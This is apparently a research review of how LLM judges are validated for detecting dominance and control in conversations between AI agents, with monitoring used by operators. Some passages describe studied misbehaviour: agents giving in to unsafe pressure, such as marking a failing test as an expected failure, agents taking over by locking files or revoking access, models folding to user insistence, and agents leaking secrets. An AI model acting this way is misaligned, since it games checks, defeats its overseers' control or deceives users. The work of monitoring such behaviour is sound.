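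Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But the test has a serious weakness with rare categories. Suppose three coders flag the same 20 of 200 messages, and a judge never flags anything. The judge does worse than each coder on 10% of the messages and ties on the rest, so it passes with a margin of 0.15 or 0.2 but fails with 0.1. This useless judge can therefore replace experts but not crowd workers, even if both groups gave the same labels.

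Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest weighting each message in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. The 20 dominating messages then count as much as the other 180 together, and the judge that never flags anything is 50 points behind. Without the weights, the judge with a kappa of 0.56 does worse than three coders in full agreement on 16 of the 200 messages, or 8%, and passes with margins of 0.15 and 0.2. With the weights, it is 22 points behind and fails at all three margins.

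### A band fixed in advance

Researchers can also decide beforehand how far the judge's agreement may differ from human agreement. Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, did this for 200 speeches on public safety in the UK House of Commons. Two people and a group of four models scored how well speakers justified their positions, how respectfully they referred to social groups, and whether they engaged with counterarguments. Liu, who was the lead coder, registered a band of ±0.10 before the coding began. The models could replace a coder if the following difference, with its whole 95% interval, lay inside the band:

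difference = agreement of models with lead coder − agreement of second coder with lead coder

The band has an upper limit because Liu thought unusually high agreement might mean that the models were gaming the scale.

| | AC1 between humans | AC1 between models and lead coder | 95% interval of the difference | Weighted kappa between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.070 to −0.005 | 0.12 |
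| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.080 to −0.025 | 0.25 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.064 to 0.058 | 0.05 |

The models passed on all three. However, Liu had registered weighted kappa as the main measure and switched to AC1 because most labels fell into one category. That skew is a poor explanation for the kappa of 0.05 on counterarguments. The lead coder gave the top score to 47.5% of the speeches and the second coder gave it to 1%, so they were applying different rules.

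The result for counterarguments also depended on which human coder the models were compared with. The models' AC1 with the second coder was 0.76, 0.28 above the human baseline. If Liu had used that coder for the comparison, the models would have failed because their agreement was too high.

Fixing the band in advance prevents researchers from choosing a convenient one later, but ±0.10 may still be the wrong width. A narrow band also needs a lot of data. The judge's kappa of 0.56 and the two humans' 0.54 differ by only 0.02, but with 20 dominating messages among the 200, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.2. The interval for the difference would almost certainly extend beyond the band, and getting it inside would probably take well over a thousand messages.

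### When people barely agree

Parity tests usually get easier as the human coders get worse. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the alternative annotator test for data in which different people label different items, takes three human labels per item and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes only if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). The more the human coders disagree, the larger the drop the test allows.

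Two of the three pairs of labels now involve the judge. If H is the alpha between humans and J is the judge's agreement with a human, alpha for the mixed set is about (H + 2J) ÷ 3. The judge then needs roughly

J > H − 0.15 × (1 − H)

plus an allowance for sampling error. With humans at 0.90, the judge needs about 0.89. With humans at 0.54 it needs 0.47, and with humans at 0.20 it needs only 0.08. Below about 0.13 the requirement turns negative, so a judge that labels at random can pass.

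Simulations by Omar and colleagues fit this arithmetic. A random judge began to pass only when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, which keeps out random judges but still lets very poor ones pass.

The test works well when the human labels are good. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on a set of photographs with known answers, where human alpha was 0.88. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those passed, and none of the other 36 did. Across all their datasets, judges with a standard prompt passed in 71 of 201 cases.

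Results are much harder to interpret when the coders are unreliable. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one person at a time in a group with GPT-4o mini and checked whether alpha stayed within a band based on human variation. The model passed at rating films, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. People like different films, so there was little agreement for the model to reduce.

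On a second task, judging whether political statements were true, alpha between humans was 0.098. Passing required a p-value below 0.05. The model and random labels both failed, but random labels came closer, with a p-value of 0.092 against the model's 0.155. Each group had 43 people, so replacing one of them barely changed alpha, however the replacement labeled the statements.

An LLM can also score highly on the alternative annotator test when the human coders agree little with each other. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of language models' internal activations, an LLM had a winning rate of 1.0, the maximum, on one labelling task. The human coders' average kappa with each other was 0.29, and the LLM's with them was 0.44.

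Such a pass shows that the judge is about as useful as one more coder of the same kind, which is reassuring only if one would trust that coder. If two coders each flag 10% of messages and have a kappa of 0.54, each flags only 59% of the messages the other flagged. The low agreement could come from carelessness, a vague codebook or ambiguous messages, and the judge's pass doesn't show which.

It also doesn't show how accurate the judge is. If all errors are independent, a kappa of 0.56 between judge and coders, and 0.54 among the coders themselves, implies that the judge has a respectable kappa of 0.76 with the true labels. But if the judge shares the coders' mistakes, its real accuracy could be much lower. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to always report human agreement and, if it is low, to use a smaller margin and more items.

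### What a pass permits

The rules give the judge in the 200-message table these verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict on a kappa of 0.56 |
|---|---|
| Krippendorff's 0.80 and 0.667 | Fails both |
| Landis and Koch's bands | Moderate |
| Parity with humans at 0.54 | Passes |
| Parity with humans at 0.80 | Fails |
| Alternative annotator test, three coders in full agreement | Passes with margins of 0.15 and 0.2, fails with 0.1 |
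| The same test, weighted for the rare label | Fails with all three margins |
| Band of ±0.10 around humans at 0.54 | Fails for lack of data |

A judge that fails Krippendorff's cut-offs may still be usable for counting control attempts in a large corpus, since a researcher who knows its error rates can correct the total. A parity pass is less useful here because it doesn't establish the right total. One of Liu's two coders gave the top score for counterarguments to 95 speeches and the other to 2, so a judge that matched either coder would have reproduced that coder's total.

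None of these verdicts justifies ranking models, because each pools messages from all the models, which can hide a judge's weakness in scoring one model's style. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a judge separately in each domain where people will use it and correcting for the number of tests. For a ranking, each model's messages should count as a separate domain.

Flagging single transcripts is the most demanding use. Liu distinguishes between using models as a second coder with a person and using them alone, and rejects using them alone for counterarguments even though they passed. The same distinction makes sense for an operator. Matching human coders at a kappa of 0.54 might justify letting a judge suggest transcripts for someone to read, but not letting it suspend agents by itself. Even a kappa above 0.80 wouldn't settle whether it should suspend them, because kappa doesn't distinguish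 a missed lockout from a false alarm.

An operator can instead set the pass mark in terms of those two errors. Suppose 10 transcripts in 1,000 contain a real lockout, as in the earlier example, and the staff can read 30 flagged ones. If the judge catches all 10, only 20 of the flagged transcripts can be false alarms, which is a false positive rate of about 2%. The operator can write down that limit and a minimum recall before the test, and require the judge to meet both even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error.

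## How have judges of control and pressure in model conversations been checked?

An operator who has set a minimum recall still needs people to label transcripts independently, using the judge's rules, to check whether the judge meets it. Seven recent studies used a judge to score something close to dominance, and their checks on the judge differ widely. Four of them studied conversations between AI agents, while the other three studied conversations between a user and a model and so are weaker evidence about agents that share files and compete over them.

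None of the four agent-to-agent studies used trained coders to apply relational control coding, which classifies messages into categories such as one-up and one-down. Each team wrote its own labels, and these capture different parts of dominance.

### What the judges labelled

Wu and colleagues scripted the pressure in their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark. In one coding task, a tech lead asks the tested model to mark a faulty test as an expected failure, then suggests a loophole, then offers to make the change personally. Every line of the script is a control attempt by design, so the judges only have to decide whether it succeeded. Their accuracy at this can't show whether they would find control attempts in an ordinary transcript.

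*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) gave pairs of agents roles of unequal rank, such as principal and teacher. GPT-5 then labelled each conversation for whether one agent had persuaded the other, or whether an agent had complied with an unsafe request. When the agents ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, persuasion succeeded in 30.9% of conversations when the persuader had the higher rank and 25.0% when it had the lower. These labels fit the definition of dominance as changing another agent's position, but they cover whole conversations and don't show which message changed the position.

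The closest match to a control attempt and its acceptance comes from spoken dialogue. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) connected pairs of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. In one task, a "presser" has a minute to get a partner's permission for something, such as a signature on a form before a vehicle leaves. The partner is instructed to answer briefly and avoid committing. Claude Opus 5 labels whether the presser asked and whether the partner agreed.

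In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for AI agents, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt, rather than the agents' messages, from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised dominance. A prompt modelled on Donald Trump's *The Art of the Deal*, with instructions to lie and threaten, scored 100. Another, "Therapist 2.0", scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth, because it told the agent to build rapport but also to open with an extreme offer.

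A prompt score measures what someone told an agent to do, so it is more like a personality questionnaire than a record of behaviour. Ericson's questionnaire scores barely predicted how his couples talked. Vaccaro and colleagues found stronger links in their transcripts. Agents with dominant prompts used fewer subjunctive phrases (a correlation of −0.41) and asked more direct questions (0.31), but the prompt scores account for only about 17% of the variation in subjunctive phrases and 10% in direct questions. A relational control coder would also score a question as one-down if it continued from the previous message, even though agents with dominant prompts asked more direct questions.

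Two of the user-to-model studies label how a model responds to pressure from a user. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* labels a single challenge in several layers, including what happens to the disputed claim and whether the model keeps its authority, refers the user to an outside expert or yields to the user. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models with a user who insisted, begged or flattered for four turns. Six language models labelled whether each tested model held its position or gave in, and how.

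### Did the checkers see the judge's answer?

Wu and colleagues ran the most clearly blind of the agent-to-agent checks. Their two checkers saw the same context, message and label definitions as the judges, but not the judges' choices. The checkers labelled separate sets of messages, 40 in total, and matched the judges on 33. With so few messages, the 95% interval for raw agreement runs from about 68% to 91%.

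The kappa of 0.81 is less impressive than it looks. With raw agreement of 82.5%, it implies chance agreement of only about 8%. This is likely because the calculation pooled the labels from all tasks, so two random labels would rarely match. But each task has its own list of labels, and a person labelling a message chooses only from that list. With four labels used equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and kappa 0.77. If chance agreement were 50%, because most messages got the same label, kappa would be 0.65.

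Vijjini and colleagues instead showed three annotators the judge's label for each conversation and asked whether they agreed with it. The annotators agreed in 80% of cases on one task and 83% on the other.

A judge can get agreement more easily from coders who see its label first than from coders who label blind. Suppose that people have a firm view on 140 of 200 messages and would accept either label on the other 60. The judge gets 126 of the 140 right. A blind coder who picks labels at random for the 60 open messages will match the judge on about 30 of them, so agreement is 156 out of 200, or 78%. A coder who sees the judge's label first will accept all 60, which raises agreement to 93%. A second judge with the opposite label on all 60 would also get 93%. Reviewer's message "I've already merged the cache branch and locked the file" could be one of the 60. Many people would probably accept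 either "control attempt" or "status report", depending on which label they saw.

The annotators may also have worked quickly. The researchers estimate that they paid $15 an hour and about $135 in total, which covers about nine hours of work. If each annotator judged all 300 conversations, they spent an average of about 36 seconds on each one, and some conversations ran to 15 turns.

Even under these favorable conditions, the judge may have a serious weakness. When the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged unsafe compliance in about 8% of conversations, and the annotators rejected its label in 16% of the conversations they checked. If the checked conversations were typical, the judge would flag 8 in every 100 and the annotators would reject 16 labels. If all 8 flags were right, the 16 rejections would all be cases of unsafe compliance that the judge missed, so it would have found 8 of 24.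 If some flags were wrong, it would have found an even smaller share. Its recall by the annotators' standard would therefore be at most one third, despite 84% agreement. Recall could be higher if the researchers deliberately oversampled conversations with unsafe compliance, but they don't say how they chose which ones to check.

The reporting also has smaller problems. The text gives the 83% for persuasion and the 80% for unsafe compliance, but the results table reverses them. The text also gives kappas of 0.64 and 0.62 without making clear whether they measure agreement among the annotators or between the annotators and the judge.

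Showing people the judge's labels is sometimes useful, because it can help them notice things they missed. Parikh and two student assistants first labelled 50 transcripts without any machine labels, using 17 codes for how a model held its position or gave in. Their alpha was only 0.46. Parikh then reviewed all three sets of labels alongside the machines' labels, accepting 113 additional marks and ruling out 73. Alpha between the humans rose to 0.79, and Parikh's revised labels matched the machine majority at 0.83.

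Parikh calls the 0.83 partly circular because one person made all the rulings and at least three of the six LLM judges had proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks. Four of the six judges passed the alternative annotator test against the original human labels, but none passed against the revised ones.

But one comparison suggests that the revision wasn't mere deference to the machines. Parikh revised his labels before the second person started coding, and that person never saw the machine labels. On the two codes to which the revision had added most, Parikh's kappa with the second person rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80. For those codes at least, the machine labels mostly matched things that another human reader also saw. With a dominance judge, it therefore makes sense to have people label blind, report that agreement, and only then let them see the judge's labels and revise their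 own.

Sometimes readers can't tell whether a check was blind. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the second expert worked without seeing the judge's labels or the first expert's, but the paper doesn't specify what the first expert saw. On the authority layer, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.78, while the kappa between the two experts was only 0.56. If the first expert had seen the judge's labels, that could explain the gap. The gap could also have an innocent cause, such as the first expert having helped write the codebook in the judge's prompt. Either way, the second expert's labels would make the better reference.

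The judge also did worse on authority than the 0.78 suggests. Its F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, averaged 0.64 across the three authority labels. If models kept their authority in about three quarters of the sample, as they did in the full data, the 91% raw agreement implies an F1 of at least 0.94 for that label, so the other two average at most 0.49. One of those two is yielding to the user, the label a study of dominance would need most.

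### The label in the middle

Several of these judges had trouble with cases between yes and no. Vijjini and colleagues first asked their judge for three labels, such as no, partial and full compliance, and annotators accepted only about two thirds of its labels. After the researchers merged "partial" with "full", the figure rose to 80% or more, and they used the merged labels for all their results. Some improvement was to be expected, because merging labels can never lower raw agreement. The annotators had only agreed or disagreed with each label, so it is also unclear how the researchers got the new figure. An annotator who disagreed with "partial" might have meant either "full" or "no".

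The clearest case is the claim layer in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, where a model can maintain, soften, drop or replace its original claim. On the responses where the two experts agreed about the claim, the judge agreed with them only 44.9% of the time, even though kappa was nearly the same between judge and expert (0.52) as between the experts (0.54). If the distinction were simply hard for everyone, which would explain the similar kappas, the judge should have done best on the responses where the experts agreed.

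The two kappas also come from different samples. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses they both labelled, and the judge matched them on 31 of those 69. Even if it also matched the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62. So despite the apparent parity, the judge did worse than the second expert on the same responses.

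The judge seems to have used a different threshold from both experts for when a claim counted as softened rather than maintained. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", its labels matched the experts' consensus 85.2% of the time. The judge can therefore detect whether a model gave up its claim, but its count of softened claims is doubtful.

Kim and colleagues found a similar difference in ratings of role adherence, meaning whether a voice model stayed in its assigned role. Human experts used "partly" 40% less often than Claude Opus 5. This had little effect on the scores because the researchers counted "partly" as a yes.

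Dominance has a large middle category too. Coder might answer Planner's order with "OK, once the cache tests pass", which accepts the task but not the timing. If the codebook has no rule for conditional acceptance, the judge and the human coders will each apply their own. Merging such answers with plain acceptance could avoid the problem, but it would give Planner full credit for an order that Coder partly refused. It is better to write the rule first and, if merging still seems necessary, to decide on it before looking at the agreement figures.

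### Whose reading was the standard?

Parikh provides the best evidence that a codebook improves a judge of this kind. Before running any model, he wrote down which position the model should keep in each scene. In one scene, a user who claims to teach maths insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and a model folds if it gives 54 as the answer or says that it might be. Under a further rule, a model that gives up its position in any reply has folded, even if it recovers later.

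With this codebook, the six language models agreed with Parikh's own labels on 198 transcripts at kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. With an earlier set of rules, the same models reached kappas of 0.68 to 0.81 on the same transcripts. Parikh concludes that the improvement came from the codebook and not from the models' general competence.

That is probably right, but the comparison favours the codebook, because the person who wrote it also supplied the reference labels. Judges who follow other rules would match his labels less often even if those rules were equally good. The result shows that language models can learn one careful person's idea of giving in from written instructions, but not that other people would classify the same responses that way. In one scene, a user plans to leave nursing school for an online shop, and a model that warns the user twice and then apologises for the warning counts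 as having given in. Some people would surely object to that label, and Parikh acknowledges that many readers will find the response reasonable.

Vaccaro and colleagues also relied on an author, who independently rated some of the prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many or how closely those ratings agreed with GPT-4.5's. In multi-issue negotiations that ended in a deal, a prompt dominance score of 100 rather than 0 was associated with about 41 more points for the agent, on top of a baseline of about 1,800. Reporting the agreement would help readers judge whether the effect of dominance is really that small or GPT-4.5's scores were too noisy to show a larger one.

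Kim and colleagues used five human experts, more than any other team here reports for one label. The experts judged 140 performances, each by one model in one conversation. Claude Opus 5 matched their majority verdict on 89.3% of the performances, while pairs of experts agreed 77% to 88% of the time. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because a majority verdict varies less than a single expert's. The researchers don't state whether the experts saw Claude's labels.

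Those checks all concerned role adherence. The labels closest to dominance were whether the presser asked permission and whether the partner granted it, and the only check on them was to compare Claude Opus 5's answers with those of a second language model, Claude Sonnet 5. Across 1,080 conversations, the two judges gave the same answer on asking in 86.2% and on granting in 89.9%. Partners granted permission in about 15% of conversations, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched Claude Opus 5 about 85% of the time. If both judges answered "yes" equally often, their kappa for granting permission was about 0.6.

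The two judges' disagreements are more informative than the percentages. Claude Sonnet 5 more often counted implicit requests and hedged agreements, while Claude Opus 5 rejected them. Human coders writing a codebook for dominance would also have to decide whether to count each of these, and comparing two models can't show what people would decide.

### Which way did the control run?

A judge can correctly detect control in a conversation but be wrong about who has it. The classifier in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), a study of conversations between users and models, made this error when it flagged conversations where control went in the opposite direction from the one it was meant to detect.

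Such errors are easy to make when a prompt describes a relationship, such as one party deferring to the other, because the same words of command and deference appear in the transcript whichever party is in charge. A judge asked to find messages in which Reviewer controls Planner might flag Planner's "No. Login first." because the message is plainly about control, even though Planner is giving the order.

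Wu and colleagues found such a mistake among their 40 messages. The judges labelled a message as an objection when it approved a change to the test. They therefore counted a reply that gave in as resistance, which is worse than confusing resistance with hedging.

The judge that Vijjini and colleagues used could also have mixed up the two speakers. They asked it whether "the assistant" was convinced by "the user", but both speakers were AI agents with job titles. Unless the transcript labelled them as user and assistant, the judge had to infer which agent was which. The annotators could have caught a mix-up only if they knew which agent was supposed to be persuading.

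In the voice study, the label "no" for role adherence covers both a model that never performed its role and one that took over its partner's role. A model playing a doctor gets a "no" whether it starts describing symptoms like a patient or only makes small talk. The judge's high agreement with the experts therefore can't show whether it distinguishes a role swap from other failures.

A codebook for dominance can reduce these errors by making coders and judges name both parties, as in "Reviewer tries to direct Planner", instead of marking a message as controlling. Naming the wrong controller should then count as two errors, because the judge has missed the real attempt and credited one to an agent that didn't make it. If a judge finds all 50 control attempts in a sample but names the wrong controller in 10, its recall is 100% for the presence of control but only 80% for who controls whom,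 and it also has 10 false positives. Researchers can easily test for the problem by swapping two agents' names throughout a transcript and checking that the judge's labels swap too.

### Checks that need no human labels

Some evidence about control doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a message. In one task that Kim and colleagues designed, one voice model tries to get another to reveal a secret, such as the name of the cottage where a guest is staying, and a text search detects whether the other model said it.

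The search accurately detects whether the secret leaked, but not why. When the model PersonaPlex was the attacker, its partners leaked the secret in 46% of conversations. PersonaPlex asked for the secret in only 55% of conversations and obtained it in 56% of those, or about 31% of all conversations. Roughly a third of the leaks therefore came without any demand, and a dominance score based on leaks alone would wrongly count them as control by PersonaPlex.

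Speaking time has the opposite weakness, since an agent can talk for most of a conversation without obtaining anything from its partner. Against partners that avoided committing themselves, the model Raon-SpeechChat spoke for 63% of the time in which only one model was speaking and got permission in 17% of conversations. MiniCPM-o spoke for 41% and got permission in 19%.

Parikh used text searches to check the judges. A search for phrases in which a model refers to itself correlated at 0.75 with how often the machine coders recorded a model citing its own rules or nature. A search for empathetic phrases correlated at 0.71 with the coded rate of empathy. Text searches can't repeat a language model's misreadings, so these correlations are reassuring about the overall pattern. However, two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different transcripts. For dominance, a search for commands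 would find "drop the cache work" but miss the locked file. The action log would show the lock, and possibly what happened just before it.

Using judges from several developers can reveal whether a judge favours its own family of models, but it cannot detect a mistake that all the judges share. Wu and colleagues used two Claude models as their main judges, so they had four models from other developers relabel 184 messages. They found no sign that the Claude judges were lenient towards Claude models, but the test could reliably detect leniency only if it affected about 19% or more of the Claude models' messages. Parikh removed each developer's coders in turn and found that the differences between developers' models remained.

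Wu and colleagues also read all 315 failed runs in the two parts of the benchmark about unsafe pressure and misconduct. In 19 of them, or 6%, a grading error had decided the verdict. Reading only the failures can reveal models that failed unfairly, but not models that passed unfairly. The equivalent for a dominance judge would be to read only the flagged messages, which would reveal false alarms but not missed takeovers.

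### The checks side by side

The table covers the six studies other than *Who's in Charge?*. A study has separate rows if it checked different labels in different ways. Percentages are raw agreement.

| Study and label | Judge | Who checked | Blind? | Sample | Between humans | Judge and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent to agent** | | | | | | |
| Wu and colleagues: replies to scripted pressure | Two Claude models, with GPT-5 settling disagreements | Two people | Yes | 40 messages | Not measured | 82.5%, kappa 0.81 |
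| Vijjini and colleagues: persuasion and unsafe compliance | GPT-5 | Three annotators | No | 300 conversations | Unclear | 80% and 83% |
| Kim and colleagues: staying in role | Claude Opus 5 | Five experts | Not stated | 140 performances | 77% to 88% | 89.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: requests and permission | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 only | No human check | 1,080 conversations | Not measured | Not measured |
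| Vaccaro and colleagues: dominance in prompts | GPT-4.5 | One author | Described as independent | Not reported | Not measured | Not reported |
| **User to model** | | | | | | |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*: fate of the claim | Llama 3.3 70B | Two experts | Second expert yes, first not stated | 320 responses, 100 of them by both | Kappa 0.54 | Kappa 0.52 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*: who keeps authority | Llama 3.3 70B | The same two experts | As above | As above | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.78 |
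| Parikh: held or folded | Six language models | The author | Described as independent | 198 transcripts | Not measured on this sample | Kappa 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Parikh: manner of holding or folding | Majority of the same six | The author and two students | At first, but not during revision | 50 transcripts | Alpha 0.46, or 0.79 after revision | 0.83 after revision |

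## Does a judge that passed once stay valid for new agents, tasks and judge versions?

An agreement figure applies to one judge, using one prompt and codebook, on one population of texts. Changing any of these can change the figure. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, merging four labels into two nearly doubled the judge's agreement with the experts' consensus, although the model and the responses stayed the same.

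Researchers often check a judge once and then use it more widely. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) is a fairly careful example. Two annotators with chemistry expertise coded 166 utterances from six tutoring sessions and clarified the codebook. The researchers then refined a prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 230 utterances from ten more sessions, until its mean kappa with the human labels reached 0.86. They applied the prompt to all 1,260 sessions and to tutor responses from a separate controlled comparison. The labelled sessions support using the judge on the other sessions if the two sets are similar, but they give weaker support for using it on the controlled comparison, where responses may differ from those in ordinary tutoring.

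### From one kind of human talk to another

*An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (Friedman, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gives an early measurement of how much accuracy a judge can lose on new conversations. The researchers first taught Claude 2 a 19-code scheme using several hundred sentences, each written as a perfect example of one code. One code, contentious communication, covered threats, hostility, criticism and stressing one's power. Claude 2 correctly coded 96% of new example sentences, but matched the human coders only 30% of the time on four real transcripts. Friedman and colleagues attributed the drop to the halting, incomplete way people talk, and to the fact that human coders could follow the whole conversation.

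They then switched to a 13-code scheme and put five human-coded transcripts in the prompt, all from a simulated negotiation called The Sweet Shop. With Claude 3 Opus, the match was 73% on transcripts of that simulation and 65% on 12 transcripts of two other simulations.

The eight-point drop in agreement may reflect a doubling of the model's error rate. New coders reviewed 100 cases where the model and the original coders disagreed, without knowing who had assigned which label, and sided with the model 68% of the time. Friedman and colleagues therefore estimate that the model was right on 73 + 0.68 × 27, or 91%, of the Sweet Shop units. Their estimate for the other simulations is 82%. If they used the same method, the new coders sided with the model only about half the time there, and its error rate rose from 9% to 18%. Both estimates assume that a label was right whenever the model and the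 original coders agreed on it.

The researchers tried five sets of example transcripts and kept the one with the highest match on The Sweet Shop. This probably raised the 73% a little, so part of the drop may not be due to the new material. These models are long out of date, and the newer evidence is mixed.

The most encouraging result comes from *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026). Small open models scored 195 practice conversations, in which medical students or trainee teachers advised a patient or parent, on qualities such as empathy and paraphrasing. Hallmen and André fitted a statistical model on two of the three collections to predict an expert's overall rating from these scores, then tested it on the third. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' ratings, compared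 with 0.47 when they fitted it on conversations from the same collection. (Adding voice and facial-expression features changed these figures to 0.53 and 0.42.) On identical test conversations, the two versions that used only the judges' scores performed almost equally, so moving to a new collection made the predictions hardly any worse.

However, only the order of the conversations carried over, not the level of the scores. The average prediction rose only from 3.28 for conversations that experts had rated 2 to 3.94 for those they had rated 5. A cut-off of 3 would probably have missed most of the weak conversations. An operator who suspends agents above a certain dominance score may likewise have to reset the threshold for each new kind of transcript, even if the judge still ranks the messages sensibly.

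In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), GPT-5 nano judged answers to engineering and cooking questions. It agreed with individual annotators 62% to 78% of the time on engineering and 62% to 80% on cooking, within the range of human agreement for both. But annotators agreed with each other more on cooking (77% on average) than on engineering (69%). The judge therefore did worse on cooking relative to the annotators, although with 60 items per subject this could be chance.

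Larger differences appear when the task changes. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges, at 0.47. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, its kappa was 0.28 and it ranked twentieth. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa rose from 0.49 on MT-Bench to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Someone choosing between these two judges on MT-Bench alone would have seen almost no difference.

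The texts a judge scores can also change because different models write them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem, using answers from older, weaker models. All the judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Training on the newer answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training. These were fairly small, specially trained models, and a large general model with a codebook in its prompt may lose less accuracy. But a dominance judge will also have to score agents built on models that did not exist when it passed its test.

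### From human talk to agent transcripts

No published study seems to have tested one judge with the same dominance codebook on both human conversations and agent transcripts, with people checking its labels on both. We can only reason about the likely effects, with some help from measurements on other material.

Agents usually have assigned roles, and every message carries its sender's name, which is rarely wrong. This should reduce mistakes about who is controlling whom. Hallmen and André measured the effect of wrong speaker labels in human speech, after a microphone failure in one collection left 16% of speech segments with the wrong speaker. Correcting the labels raised the correlation for that collection from 0.40 to 0.49.

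On the other hand, a job title such as "Planner" could lead a judge to read authority into a neutral message. This is a guess for job titles, but judges do respond to other labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated lists of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called a list the judge's own than when it credited another language model, regardless of which model had made the list.

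Agents routinely hand over work by giving orders, whereas Ericson's couples hardly gave any. If the codebook counts every order, whether or not the agent's role allows it, handovers are easy cases and should raise the judge's recall. If it excludes orders that the role allows, the judge has to distinguish "Coder, take the login bug" from "Coder, drop what Reviewer gave you", and false alarms will probably increase. These predictions are also untested, but people could check them with little effort by labelling a few dozen handovers.

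Agents also tend to write complete, polite sentences. Complete sentences should make judging easier, since Friedman and colleagues partly blamed broken speech for the fall from 96% to 30%. But uniform politeness may hide attempts at control. Among people, rudeness and control often go together, so a judge can score human arguments well by detecting rudeness. If every agent in a team writes "Happy to help! Could you hand over the lock?", that judge may miss control attempts phrased as polite requests. Nobody appears to have measured how much judges rely on rudeness.

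Control through tools is probably the largest difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge finds 90% of control attempts made in words, but only 20% of those made by locking a file or revoking access, which the chat mentions in passing. If one attempt in five is of the second kind, recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%. If half of them are, recall drops by 21 points to 55%, even though the judge is as good as before at each kind. Friedman and colleagues met the underlying problem when they left lying out of their scheme, because a model that sees only the transcript can't know what is true. With agents, researchers can add the action log to the judge's prompt, which might bring errors below the level for human talk.

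Transcript length matters too. Friedman and colleagues found that their model coded well only about 100 sentences at a time, so their program split longer transcripts. Current models can read much more, but the lock that explains message 400 may date from message 30, and a judge that sees the whole transcript may still overlook it. To measure this, researchers could have the judge label the same messages twice, once with the previous 20 messages and once with the whole transcript, and compare both sets of labels with human ones.

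Finally, agreement figures depend on how common dominating messages are, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. In a team whose leader gives constant orders, 40% of messages might be dominating, compared with 10% in the 200-message table. By arithmetic alone, the judge from that table would then have a raw agreement of 81% instead of 92%, but its kappa would rise slightly, from 0.56 to 0.59, and 90% of its flags would be correct instead of 60%. A lower or similar agreement figure on agent transcripts therefore doesn't show whether the judge got worse.

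### The same judge, asked again

A judge may also change its answer when the text stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, about 14% of runs differed from the judge's majority verdict, with a rate of 24% on 15 of the questions and only 3% on the other 14. The order of the two answers varied between runs, which may explain some of the differences and wouldn't affect a judge that labels single messages.

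Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, strongly affects how consistently a judge scores. At a temperature of zero, dissent fell to 3% for GPT-4o-mini and 8% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement over five runs at temperature zero for every combination of 12 models and three prompts. Norman and colleagues, also using temperature zero, found that 16 judges had an average test-retest reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench.

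A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.99, but when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time.

Taking a majority over several runs doesn't fix such errors. Friedman and colleagues ran their model five times and reported a code only if at least three runs agreed. Suppose Reviewer's message about the merged branch and the locked file was a takeover, according to the log, but a judge labels it a status report in 80% of runs. A single run would then be right 20% of the time, and a majority of five only 6% of the time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar limit in essay grading, where averaging repeated grades made them more stable but didn't bring them up to human accuracy.

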